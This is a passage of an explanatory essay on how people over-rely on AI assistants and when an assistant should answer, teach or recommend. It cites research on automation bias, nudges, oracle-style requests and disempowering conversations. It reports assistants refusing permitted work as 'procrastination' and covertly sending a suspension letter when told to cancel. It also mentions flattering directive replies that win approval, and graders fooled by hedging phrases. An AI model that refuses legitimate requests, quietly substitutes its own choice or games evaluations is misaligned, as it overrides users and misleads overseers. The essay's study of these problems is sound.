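Having the AI explain its answers may not fix this, because a fluent explanation can persuade people without helping them check. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments also came with explanations.

Cognitive forcing, a more demanding approach, makes people think before they can rely on the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people, who chose ingredient swaps to make a meal healthier. One version made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third made them click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation right away.

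People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a developer who trains an assistant on immediate ratings would probably eliminate those designs. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, although people who don't enjoy it may need the help more.

Shaw and Nave's participants had to click to see the AI's answer, and most of those who did followed it. The click delayed the advice but didn't require any thought. Having people answer before they see the advice does make them think, but people tend to give too much weight to an opinion they have already formed, so they may reject advice that would have corrected them.

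Answering before seeing the machine's advice also takes time. If it adds a minute per question and lets someone catch four of the ten errors in 100 answers, each caught error takes 25 minutes. If the advice is right 99% of the time and the person catches the same share of errors, each one takes more than four hours. The student revising for an exam also gets practice from that time, while the office worker benefits only from the caught errors.

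### Stated uncertainty and selective friction

Checking only the doubtful answers would take less effort than checking all of them, and an assistant can help by stating how sure it is. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with a simulated AI search engine. When it expressed uncertainty in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect.

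An assistant's statements of uncertainty help only if it is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. Language models often state errors as confidently as facts, which Ibrahim and colleagues consider a serious weakness. If an assistant hedges everything, people learn to ignore the hedges or start to reject right answers.

Selective friction slows people down only where an error is likely or costly. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and flags 20 as doubtful. If the flags are good, eight of the ten errors might be among those 20, so someone could find most of the errors by checking a fifth of the answers. Flags placed at random would cover only about two errors. Either way, people may assume that unflagged answers are correct, and miss the remaining errors more often than they would have without flags.

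Hospitals have long dealt with friction that isn't selective enough. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were justified, because the warnings were often irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who dismisses twenty useless warnings a day may also dismiss an important one.

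Remedies have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and classed the intervention's effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and neither in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, who often can't tell good advice from bad, however long a design makes them think about it. People who know the subject might benefit more.

### Is it rational to follow the better adviser?

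If an assistant is right more often than the person using it, and the person can't tell which answers are wrong, they can expect to do best by following it every time. It seems unfair to call this bias. Even in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, where the AI was wrong half the time, people with AI averaged about 51% across all questions, compared with 45.8% for those without it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

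This argument is largely right for one person with an ordinary question. The office worker who knows nothing about regression has little to gain from second-guessing a repair, though it takes almost no effort to check that the script runs and the totals look plausible. The argument is weaker when many people follow the same adviser, when a case is unusual, or when someone's job is to check.

#### Many people with one adviser

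When people make up their own minds, their mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose five committee members each have an 80% chance of independently answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. If all five instead follow an assistant that is right 90% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls to 90% because they are all wrong on the same questions.

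Ibrahim and colleagues describe the same risk on a larger scale. If several hospitals or infrastructure operators use one system, a single flaw can make them all fail at once. In financial markets, trading systems that misread the same news could set off a crash. A second AI is only a partial safeguard. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models in 2025 and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

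#### Cases the adviser seldom sees

An assistant with an overall accuracy of 90% can be much less accurate on some kinds of cases. If one case in ten is unusual, it could reach 90% by being right on 95% of ordinary cases and 45% of unusual ones. A person who gets 70% of the unusual cases right should rely on their own judgment for those and follow the assistant on the ordinary ones.

To do this, people have to recognise an unusual case, and they often can, because they know things they haven't told the assistant. The office worker may remember that the city redrew its district boundaries in June, so "North" means one area in the first half of the data and another in the second. Nothing in the file shows this change. Knowing about it is more useful here than knowing regression, but only if the office worker checks how the assistant treated the districts.

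#### People whose job is to check

Some people review a machine's work because someone else is counting on an independent check. A hospital that pays for a second reader of scans gets only one opinion if that reader always agrees with the software. Once the monthly report goes out under the office worker's name, its readers are also counting on that worker to have checked it. A reviewer who can't improve on the advice should say that they can't check it, so that somebody else does, rather than start rejecting it at random.

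In a 2023 New York case, lawyers filed a brief that cited six decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge fined them and held that using an AI tool is not improper in itself, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. It didn't matter how often ChatGPT was right. Looking up each case would have exposed the problem in minutes and taken very little skill.

Laws can require supervision more easily than they can make it work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act calls for people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to remain aware of automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent this bias. If they are right, awareness is unlikely to be enough.

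Airports use a more practical method. Their X-ray software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Screeners therefore find something often enough to keep looking, and their employer learns what share of the planted weapons they miss. An organisation could also plant errors in an assistant's output, as long as it removed every one before anyone acted on the work. This would use up some of the time the assistant saves. It would also work only for errors that someone can define in advance, such as a false total in a report, and not for advice on whether a person should leave their job.

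## Should an assistant recommend a choice that depends on the person's own values?

Nobody can deliberately plant errors in advice about leaving a job, because nobody has a correct answer to compare it with. An assistant can still help with much of the decision, which depends partly on facts and forecasts that the assistant may well know more about than the person does. The decision also depends on how much each outcome matters to the person, and they have the final say on that.

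### Facts, forecasts and weights

Suppose someone has enough savings to last three months and is choosing between resigning today and staying until they have an offer. Their rent and notice period are facts, and the chance of finding a new job before the money runs out is a forecast. How much they would mind running out of money, or spending another six months in their current job, depends on their own values.

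Suppose someone is deciding whether to resign today and look for a new job. They give a score of 100 to finding one in time and 0 to running out of money. If the chance of finding one in time is 0.6, resigning is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average. Someone who is only bored at work might give staying a score of 75, so they should stay, while someone who dreads every morning might give it 40, so they should leave. These two people agree about every fact and forecast, so a single answer to "should I resign?" would be wrong for one of them.

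Suppose the assistant has good evidence that p is 0.8. Resigning is then worth 80, and the bored person should resign too, although their weights haven't changed. So an assistant can reverse a decision by correcting a forecast, without telling the person what to care about.

Few people could give such scores reliably, and thinking about a choice can change the scores. The person has the last word on the weights, but an assistant can still discuss them. It might remind someone that last week they said evenings at home mattered more than salary. Herzog and Hertwig (2024), in *Boosting*, draw on the economist Amartya Sen's view that autonomous people can apply "reasoned scrutiny" to their values as well as their actions.

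People often mix factual claims and value judgments in conversation. "My manager is toxic" contains a claim about what the manager does and a judgment of it. The assistant has usually heard only one side, so it may know little even about the facts.

### Paternalism, nudges and boosts

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. Two objections to it are that people usually know their own lives best and that they have a right to choose even when they choose badly. Neither rules out giving an opinion. John Stuart Mill, who made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859), thought a person's own good was a reason to argue with or persuade them, but not to compel them. An assistant that recommends staying in a job does not compel anyone. It comes closer to paternalism if it leaves out an option it disapproves of or refuses to write a resignation letter.

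The best argument for some paternalism is that people make mistakes by their own standards. For example, someone might stay in a job they dislike because they have already given it eight years, although those years are gone whatever they do. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested whether AI helps with this bias and three others. It gave 3,793 adults in the UK and US either no AI or AI advice that came on request, came by default, or encouraged them to reflect. AI could reduce the biases, but its effect depended on the bias and on how the advice was designed.

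Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a mild form of paternalism in their book *Nudge*. A nudge changes how a choice is presented so that people predictably choose differently, without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Examples include enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out and putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. In *Nudging and Boosting*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with boosts, which build people's ability to choose for themselves. A nudge towards saving might raise pension contributions automatically with each pay rise, while a boost might teach simple rules for managing money.

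One of the best-known boosts teaches people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have sepsis, 80% of those with sepsis have certain symptoms, and 10% of the others have the same symptoms. Out of 100 patients, 8 will have both sepsis and the symptoms, and 9 will have the symptoms without sepsis. So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms, or 47%, have sepsis. In a 2001 study by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer, people who had learned this method could still use it 15 weeks later.

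Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest telling a nudge from a boost by removing the intervention. It was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour, and more likely a boost if the new behaviour lasts. An assistant that always lists "stay" first is nudging. One that shows someone how to separate what they expect to happen from how much it matters to them may be boosting, if they can do it on their own in their next career decision.

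Herzog and Hertwig consider nudging questionable where people's goals are uncertain, vary widely or conflict, and all three are common when people think about leaving a job. But they say a boost works only for people with the ability and motivation to learn, and someone worn out by a bad job may have little of either. Both papers are by advocates of boosts, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff don't claim that boosts would change behaviour more than nudges. The evidence for nudges is disputed. A 2022 meta-analysis by Maximilian Maier and colleagues found no evidence for them after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, although the evidence for default settings is strong.

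An open recommendation doesn't fit neatly into either directing or equipping. Someone who reads "I'd stay, because your savings would last only three months" can see the influence and argue with it. Many nudges, by contrast, work through things people say they don't care about, such as an option's position in a list, and people may not notice they are being nudged.

### What people ask assistants to decide

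In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied how often people ask language models for a judgment or decision on a personal matter. They call this using the model as an oracle, and they pair each kind of oracle request with one that leaves the judgment to the person. The table applies their scheme to the job.

| What the person is trying to do | Request to an oracle | Request for help in working it out |
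|---|---|---|
| Understand themselves or others | Is my manager trying to push me out? | What else could explain how my manager is behaving? |
| Judge what is right | Would it be selfish to leave now? | How might my colleagues and my family each see it? |
| Choose what to do | Should I resign? | What are some ways to approach this decision? |
| Say something to others | Write a message telling my team I'm leaving | Here's my message. Make it warmer |

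One study used a language model to sort about 68,000 public prompts and 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories. In the public prompts, people who wanted to understand or judge something asked the model to tell them the answer more than 90% of the time. People choosing what to do asked it to tell them only about 45% of the time. So people seem more willing to let a model tell them what a text message means than what to do about it, although what the message means may determine what they do.

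In the donated messages, which run from December 2022 to August 2026, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year for the same person. Someone who began at 50% would be at about 58% a year later. Oracle requests per person more than doubled each year, but so did messages of all kinds, so oracle requests' share of all messages stayed about level. One of the public collections, covering April 2023 to May 2024, showed no significant change in the overall share of oracle requests.

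Asking for a decision was the most common kind of personal request in the donated chats, but the donors ranked it third, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind they made most often. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to use models less as oracles, and one reported feeling "a little gross". When asked how they would like an AI to respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and reaching their own conclusion, 22 leaned towards reaching their own conclusion, and 6 towards being told.

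The labels may have contributed to the discomfort. Donors saw their requests divided into "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would want a high score on the first. "Ask for an opinion" would describe many of the same requests and sound much less worrying. The donors were also a small group willing to upload years of chats, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether anyone changed their habits. Still, if people don't know how often they ask an assistant to judge for them, their continued use of it is weak evidence that they have chosen to rely on its judgment.

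### When an assistant takes over a judgment

Sharma and colleagues used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, looking at both the requests and the replies. They rated the three kinds of disempowerment potential: false beliefs, value judgments that aren't the person's own, and actions that don't fit the person's values. Each kind had four levels, from none to severe. For actions, occasionally asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life counted as severe.

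Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was more common in personal matters, at about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% on health and wellness, compared with less than 1% on software development.

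These figures measure a risk, and many of the conversations may have done no harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor also has disempowering potential, because a patient depends on the doctor for both treatment and an understanding of the illness. That dependence becomes disempowering only if the doctor fails to act in the patient's interest as the patient sees it. For the same reason, they don't consider deference or lost skills disempowering in themselves.

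In one group of conversations, people repeatedly asked the assistant what to say to a romantic interest. The assistant wrote complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as waiting three or four hours before sending, and people appeared to send them almost unchanged. In other conversations, the assistant had heard only one side but still called the person's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the person to leave. Some people who sent messages written by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

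Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. The true rate is probably higher, since a person who regrets a message has little reason to tell the assistant. The analysis found no clear cases of people adopting value judgments that weren't theirs, but these would be especially hard to detect because the person may not know it has happened.

### Why approval doesn't discourage it

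Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. This may be because people like flattery and firm answers, but some of them may have received good advice. The researchers couldn't compare these ratings with how the same people would have rated a less directive reply.

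Ratings were far below average when the conversation showed that someone had acted against their values, partly because researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of those cases. But ratings were still above average when people had come to believe something false, and people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

A preference model might correct for this if it gave such replies lower scores. To test whether one does, Sharma and colleagues had a language model write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and another model judged which were disempowering. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best reply from larger and larger sets of these. The share of its picks that were disempowering hardly changed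 as the sets grew, whereas it would have fallen if the model had disfavoured such replies.

So this preference model would have neither solved the problem nor made it much worse. The test used artificial conversations, and the model that judged the replies was unreliable. It sometimes gave identical advice different labels because one reply added something like "but you know best". Tests that reward an assistant for leaving decisions to people could have the same weakness, since an assistant can easily add a phrase like that without changing its advice.

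Cheng and colleagues tried to make models' replies less oracle-like. Telling a model that the person wanted to work things out for themselves helped, and so did further training on pairs of replies in which the less oracle-like one was marked as better. But a model that scores the quality of replies tended to score the versions that had changed most lower, partly because they asked more clarifying questions.

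When 198 people compared the original replies with the retrained model's, those asked for their immediate preference chose the retrained model's reply 46% of the time. Those asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation chose it 53% of the time. The 53% could differ from an even split by chance, but the difference between the two groups is probably real. It fits the pattern in ordinary ratings, where the question a developer asks affects which kind of help people prefer.

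### Do people follow personal advice, and does it help them?

The largest trial on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or a relationship, and a control group discussed hobbies.

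Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed career advice somewhat less often than health advice (65% against 73%). Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Giving the model people's personal information raised the share who said they had followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

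The advice didn't seem to make people better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) was a four-week trial in which people discussed either their well-being or UK politics with an AI. According to Sharma and colleagues, that trial also found no clear lasting benefit.

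Neither result settles whether an assistant should recommend a choice. Well-being after three weeks is a poor measure of a career decision, since someone who was right to resign may spend those weeks worrying about money. The UK trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and it filtered out potentially harmful replies. It varied whether the model gave specific steps or more general advice, which made no reliable difference to how often people followed the advice. But it didn't compare a recommendation with a balanced set of considerations, so it can't show which leads to better decisions.

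Many people may also have followed advice because it was sensible, so high rates of following don't mean that people obey blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad reasons. This is reassuring about poorly argued advice, but less so about a capable assistant, which can give persuasive reasons for either choice.

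### The case for giving an opinion

Many people know that they are handing over a decision. Someone who has gone back and forth about a job for six months may have considered everything already, and may care more about ending the deliberation than about making a slightly better choice. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. If someone knowingly chooses to defer, it is hard to see why an assistant should overrule that choice to protect their autonomy. According to self-determination theory, people can rely on others autonomously.

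Someone who asks a friend "what would you do?" and gets a list of pros and cons may reasonably feel that the friend is avoiding the question. A good friend's opinion can also show the person what they want, because they notice whether it relieves or disappoints them. Cheng and colleagues describe the same benefit of tossing a coin.

The comparison has limits. A friend has usually known the person for years, will still be around if things go badly, and is one of several people they might ask. An assistant may give much the same opinion to millions of people, so a slight lean towards leaving could lead many of them to leave. People may also ask it for verdicts more readily. Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision with a partner. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages when people thought the partner was an AI, and 11% when they thought it was another participant. Both partners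 were language models, but the one presented as a person behaved differently, so people's beliefs may not explain the whole gap.

An assistant can be paternalistic by withholding help as well as by giving orders. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected public complaints about assistants that used earlier conversations against the person. One user asked for another image prompt and called it a last attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and declined to continue. These are selected complaints, so they don't show how often this happens.

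An assistant can also overrule a person while seeming to comply. In an experiment by Yang with 360 people, an assistant gave some of them a letter that suspended an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it. Three quarters of them sent it, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant objected openly instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they did send carried out the instruction. An assistant that thinks a resignation is a mistake should therefore say so, and then write the resignation letter rather than quietly substitute a request for unpaid leave.

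An assistant can't be fully neutral. Thaler and Sunstein argue that any way of presenting a choice has some influence on it. An open recommendation can leave a person freer than a slanted list of considerations does, because the person can see the assistant's view and argue with it.

Together, these arguments are enough to reject a general rule against recommendations, but they don't show that the assistant should decide how much each consideration should matter to the person. Someone can want a firm opinion and still need it to depend on what they care about, and the friend's advice is good largely because the friend knows what they care about.

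### Conditional recommendations and verdicts

A verdict gives the answer without saying which values it depends on, as in "You should leave." A conditional recommendation states them:

> If stability matters most to you, I recommend staying until you have an offer. If another six months there would be worse than borrowing money from your family, I recommend leaving now.

In terms of the earlier calculation, the assistant supplies p and explains how the person's scores would change the answer, but the person sets the scores. This is more useful than a neutral list because it connects each consideration to a choice. It is also easier to correct, since someone who thinks "I could never borrow from my family" has learned something that matters to the decision.

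Once the person has said what matters most to them, the assistant can make a recommendation without attaching a condition. "You've said you couldn't bear to borrow money, so I'd stay until you have an offer" is a definite recommendation based on the person's own priorities. If they ask what the assistant would do, it can answer as long as it states its assumptions. "I'd stay, but I'm putting a lot of weight on your savings" is frank and leaves room for them to disagree.

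A conditional recommendation can still be loaded. "If you respect yourself, leave" effectively tells the person to leave, because hardly anyone will reject the condition. Too many conditions are also unhelpful, since a reply that covers eleven possible sets of values gives a tired person more to sort through than they had before. Asking what they would regret most, or naming the one consideration that seems to decide the choice, might help more.

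If someone can't decide between two films, the assistant can pick one, since a bad choice wastes only an evening. A decision deserves more care when it is hard to reverse, when it affects other people or when the person keeps asking for verdicts on the same matter. People who worry about their own habits could make a rule in advance, such as having the assistant ask for their view before it gives its own. Herzog and Hertwig call this self-nudging. One app they describe makes people pause before they open a distracting program, and after six weeks its users opened those programs 57% less.

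### When to be direct

An assistant should correct a clear factual error directly, whatever the person values. If someone plans to start a new job in two weeks but their current contract requires three months' notice, the assistant should say that the plan breaks the contract. The decision is still the person's to make, and they might prefer to leave early and accept the consequences.

Danger can justify a more directive answer. Mill thought that if someone is about to step onto a bridge they don't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, another person may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If harm is only possible, he thought they should be warned and left to decide for themselves. When a person tells an assistant that their manager wants them to work on live wiring without protection, the assistant should tell them not to do it and explain why before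 opening a broader discussion of their career.

An assistant should also tell someone plainly how to get urgent help when they may be at immediate risk of suicide or violence. Sharma and colleagues say that safety should then come before empowerment, since encouraging someone to reflect could delay help. The person may ask only whether to resign, and a careful conditional answer would not address the danger.

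An assistant has to recognise when a person is in danger. The Oxford Internet Institute reported a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 people tried to identify a medical condition from a written scenario and decide what to do. Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warned that language models can fail to recognise when someone needs urgent help. Better models should miss fewer emergencies, but they still rely on what the person thinks to mention. If a question about resigning includes a remark such as "it won't matter soon anyway", the assistant should ask directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves before it discusses the job.

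## How can an assistant tell which kind of help a request calls for?

Most requests give an assistant much less to go on than a remark that suggests danger. The student and the office worker can paste in the same script and type "fix this", and the assistant has to choose a reply before it learns anything else about them.

### What developers prescribe

Claude's constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone without teaching them how, unless they have said they want to improve. The constitution also tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and to leave people in charge of their own work. If Claude disagrees with how someone wants a bug fixed, it can object, but should then fix it their way. If it notices other bugs, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

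According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Human agency has been one of the Model Spec's five core values since OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. OpenAI takes it to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

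That definition alone could justify a lot of unwanted lessons, but a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) limits it. The model should consider how someone might react if they had more information or more time to think. It can point out, for example, that they may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

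It makes sense to apply the same limit to the phrase "on reflection" in Claude's constitution. An assistant can tell the student who asks for code at midnight that the exam will probably cover this repair. If the student still wants the code, a guess about what they will later wish they had done isn't enough reason to refuse.

Both companies also have rules about emotional dependence. Askell and colleagues want Claude to support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares about their other sources of support. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a section from October 2025 discouraging behaviour that could add to a person's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

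OpenAI's clearest example about tutoring comes from the previous year's version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025). In the example, an app's developer tells the model to give a ninth-grade algebra student hints but no solutions, and the student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should instead offer to work through it together and ask the student how to turn the problem's description of a garden into an equation, because a developer's instructions rank above a user's. Mowshowitz finds this order of authority fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

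The 2025 version also suggested that when a request contains no instructions, someone who pastes only an error message probably wants an explanation, while someone who pastes code and failing tests probably wants a fix. This is a reasonable first guess, but it doesn't distinguish the student from the office worker, because both would paste the code.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the updated Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. One of the older examples has the same weakness. In it, someone has doubts about a relationship, and the assistant's bad reply is that the relationship must be over because they are asking. OpenAI objects that this answers the question for them. But it is also terrible advice, so the example doesn't show whether a well-reasoned recommendation would have been acceptable.

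### Learning modes

A learning mode lets people tell an assistant in advance that they want it to equip them. Anthropic introduced one for universities in April 2025 and opened it to all Claude users that August. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to Gemini a week later.

The three modes started out very similar. Claude's learning mode asks how the student would approach a problem before explaining it. Study mode asks about the student's goals and level, splits explanations into short parts and checks understanding along the way. Guided Learning also goes step by step, and adds diagrams, videos and quizzes. Anthropic also made a version of learning mode for its programming tool, Claude Code. This version writes most of a program but leaves short, marked gaps for the person to fill, which is close to a faded worked example.

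OpenAI first built study mode by giving the model written instructions instead of training a new model. This let the company change the mode quickly, but OpenAI warned that the model's behaviour would sometimes be inconsistent.

A learning mode removes much of the guesswork, because someone who switches it on has said they want to learn. But the students who most need it may never switch it on, and those who do can switch it off whenever a problem gets hard. OpenAI launched study mode without a way for parents or schools to lock it on. In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Tutor couldn't switch to GPT Base during a session, so the trial's results may not carry over to a mode that students can turn off.

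A mode also covers a whole conversation, but the right kind of help can change from one message to the next. A student learning regression in study mode may mistype the name of a data file, and guiding questions about the file name would teach them nothing about regression.

### What a request reveals

Without a mode, an assistant has to rely on evidence in the conversation, anything it remembers about the person, and its own questions.

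| Evidence | What it helps decide | Can one message show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Whether the person wants an output, a skill or help with a decision | Yes, if they mention it. Otherwise it takes memory or a question |
| Deadline | Whether they have time for a hint | Only if they mention it |
| Stakes and reversibility | How careful the reply should be | Usually, because the task itself shows them |
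| Likely recurrence | Whether a lesson would repay its time | Sometimes, as with "monthly report". Memory of similar requests is better |
| The person's level | Which hint or explanation they could use | Partly. Memory of their earlier attempts is better |
| Ability to check the answer | Whether to add a test or a warning | Seldom. It usually takes a question |
| Dependence on values | Whether people who agree on the facts could still choose differently | Yes, but the message may not show what the person's values are |

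An assistant can easily misjudge a person's skill level. A polished script used to be a sign of an experienced programmer, but a beginner can now get one from another assistant. What the person says about the script is better evidence. For example, someone who asks "Is it because the districts are words?" is already guessing at the cause of the problem, which suggests that a hint would be enough.

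An assistant also shouldn't conclude much from what a person leaves out. Suppose that 1,000 people paste in a script and type "fix this", and that 200 of them want to learn from the repair. If 30% of those 200 mention a course or an exam, compared with 1% of the other 800, then 60 learners and 8 others mention one. Such a mention raises the chance that the person is a learner from 20% to 88%. Of the 932 people who mention neither, 140 are learners, so the lack of a mention lowers the chance only from 20% to 15%.

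Memory can fill some of these gaps, but it goes out of date. A student who was revising for an exam in May might have an office job by October and send the same error with a manager waiting. Mowshowitz describes several new pages in the Model Spec on this kind of context. Under them, the model should adapt to what it knows about a person, but it should not overgeneralise from that knowledge, let it override the details of a request, or reveal private information.

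The guidance also favours using such information silently or naturally where possible. This works well for a detail such as which programming language someone uses. It works less well when the assistant decides to withhold an answer, because the person can't correct the reason if they don't know what it is. If the assistant says "You told me in May that you wanted to learn this, so I've started with a hint", the person can reply that things have changed.

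### A rule for acting under uncertainty

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set out a rule for software that has to guess what its user wants. His example was LookOut, a program that read an email the user had opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether they wanted help, or go ahead and start filling in an appointment. If p is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of acting is:

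p × (utility of acting if they have the goal) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting if they don't)

The program makes the same calculation for doing nothing, and chooses the option with the higher result.

For an assistant, p can be the probability that the person wants to learn. Suppose that equipping someone who wanted an answer costs 3, answering someone who wanted to learn costs 6, and a correct guess costs nothing. These numbers are only illustrative, as are the other costs and times below. The expected costs are:

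- Equipping: 3 × (1 − p)
- Answering: 6 × p

Equipping has a lower expected loss when p is greater than 3 / (3 + 6), or one third. At p = 0.4, the assistant should therefore give a hint even though the person is more likely to want an answer.

There is some reason to treat the second mistake, giving an unwanted solution, as worse. Someone who gets an unwanted hint can type "just fix it", but a student who has seen the solution can no longer find it alone. A deadline makes an unwanted hint more harmful. If the harm to the office worker is 12, because the figures may be late, the assistant should give a hint only when p is greater than 12 / (12 + 6), or two thirds.

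The result depends on the weight given to each mistake, which the rule doesn't specify. A student who gets the full answer will seldom complain at the time, so a developer who judges replies by people's immediate reactions will give that mistake almost no weight. The threshold then rises towards 3 / (3 + 0) = 1, and the assistant answers nearly everyone.

#### Asking first, or answering with an explanation

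Suppose a clarifying question always reveals what people want, but reading and answering it imposes a loss of 1 on everyone. Asking is then better than answering when p is above one sixth and better than equipping when p is below two thirds, so the assistant should ask when p is between those values. Asking helps most at p = 1/3, where it gives a loss of 1 and answering and equipping both give a loss of 2. If a question imposed a loss of more than 2, it would never be worth asking.

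A mixed reply fixes the problem and explains the one part that matters. Suppose its loss is 0.5 for someone who wanted only the answer, because they have an extra sentence to skip, and 2.5 for someone who wanted to learn, because they get the idea but not the practice. The table gives the expected loss for all four replies.

| Chance that the person wants to learn | Answer | Mixed reply | Question | Equip | Cheapest |
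|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.85 | Answer |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | Mixed reply |
| 40% | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Question |
| 80% | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Equip |

Given these costs, a mixed reply is a good choice when the person probably wants an answer but might want more. The two programmers in the Trio trial who questioned the assistant about its code are weak evidence for this, since they asked for the explanations themselves.

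Answers to a clarifying question are less reliable in practice than in the table. A tired student who wants to learn may still reply that they only want the code. If 40% of learners do this and the assistant takes them at their word, the expected loss from asking is 1 + (0.4 × 6 × p). Leaving out the mixed reply, asking is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.28 and 0.37, a much narrower range than one sixth to two thirds. "Do you want a hint or the answer?" is therefore a poor question for this student. "Will you have to do this without me?" is better because the student can answer with a fact instead of a preference influenced by tiredness.

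OpenAI gave similar advice in the 2025 Model Spec. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of asking, and look for the answer in the context first. It should usually attempt the task and ask at the same time. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and mention that it can do the same for another Rochester. OpenAI also warned that people who have to confirm every trivial action may get into the habit of approving everything. Constant questions about how much help someone wants could have the same effect.

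### When a lesson repays its time

How often a problem comes up matters because a lesson takes time now and saves it later. If a lesson on recoding columns takes 20 minutes and saves 5 minutes per use, it makes up the time spent after four uses. That takes four months for a monthly report but four years for an annual one, and the office worker will probably forget the lesson between annual reports.

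The time a lesson saves depends on what the person would otherwise do. It may save five minutes per use for someone who would have to search through old files for the fix. But if an assistant would repair the script in one minute, and the office worker could do it alone in half a minute after the lesson, the lesson saves only half a minute per use and takes 40 uses to make up the time spent on it.

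The better and more available the assistant is, the harder it is to justify teaching someone by the time it will save them. Other reasons can still justify a lesson, such as the student's exam or the office worker's responsibility for a monthly report. For the office worker, a two-minute explanation of what to look for may be more useful than the 20-minute lesson on making the repair.

### Replies to the three requests

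The office worker has said that the figures are due at five o'clock. That is enough to rule out a hint, so the assistant should fix the script and include a check that needs no knowledge of regression:

> The regression needs numbers, but your district column contains names. I've added this line to your script to fix it:
>
> `df = pd.get_dummies(df, columns=["district"], drop_first=True, dtype=int)`
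>
> Before you send the figures, I suggest checking that the output lists the same number of flats as your original file.

If the office worker has mentioned that this is a monthly report, a mixed reply is better:

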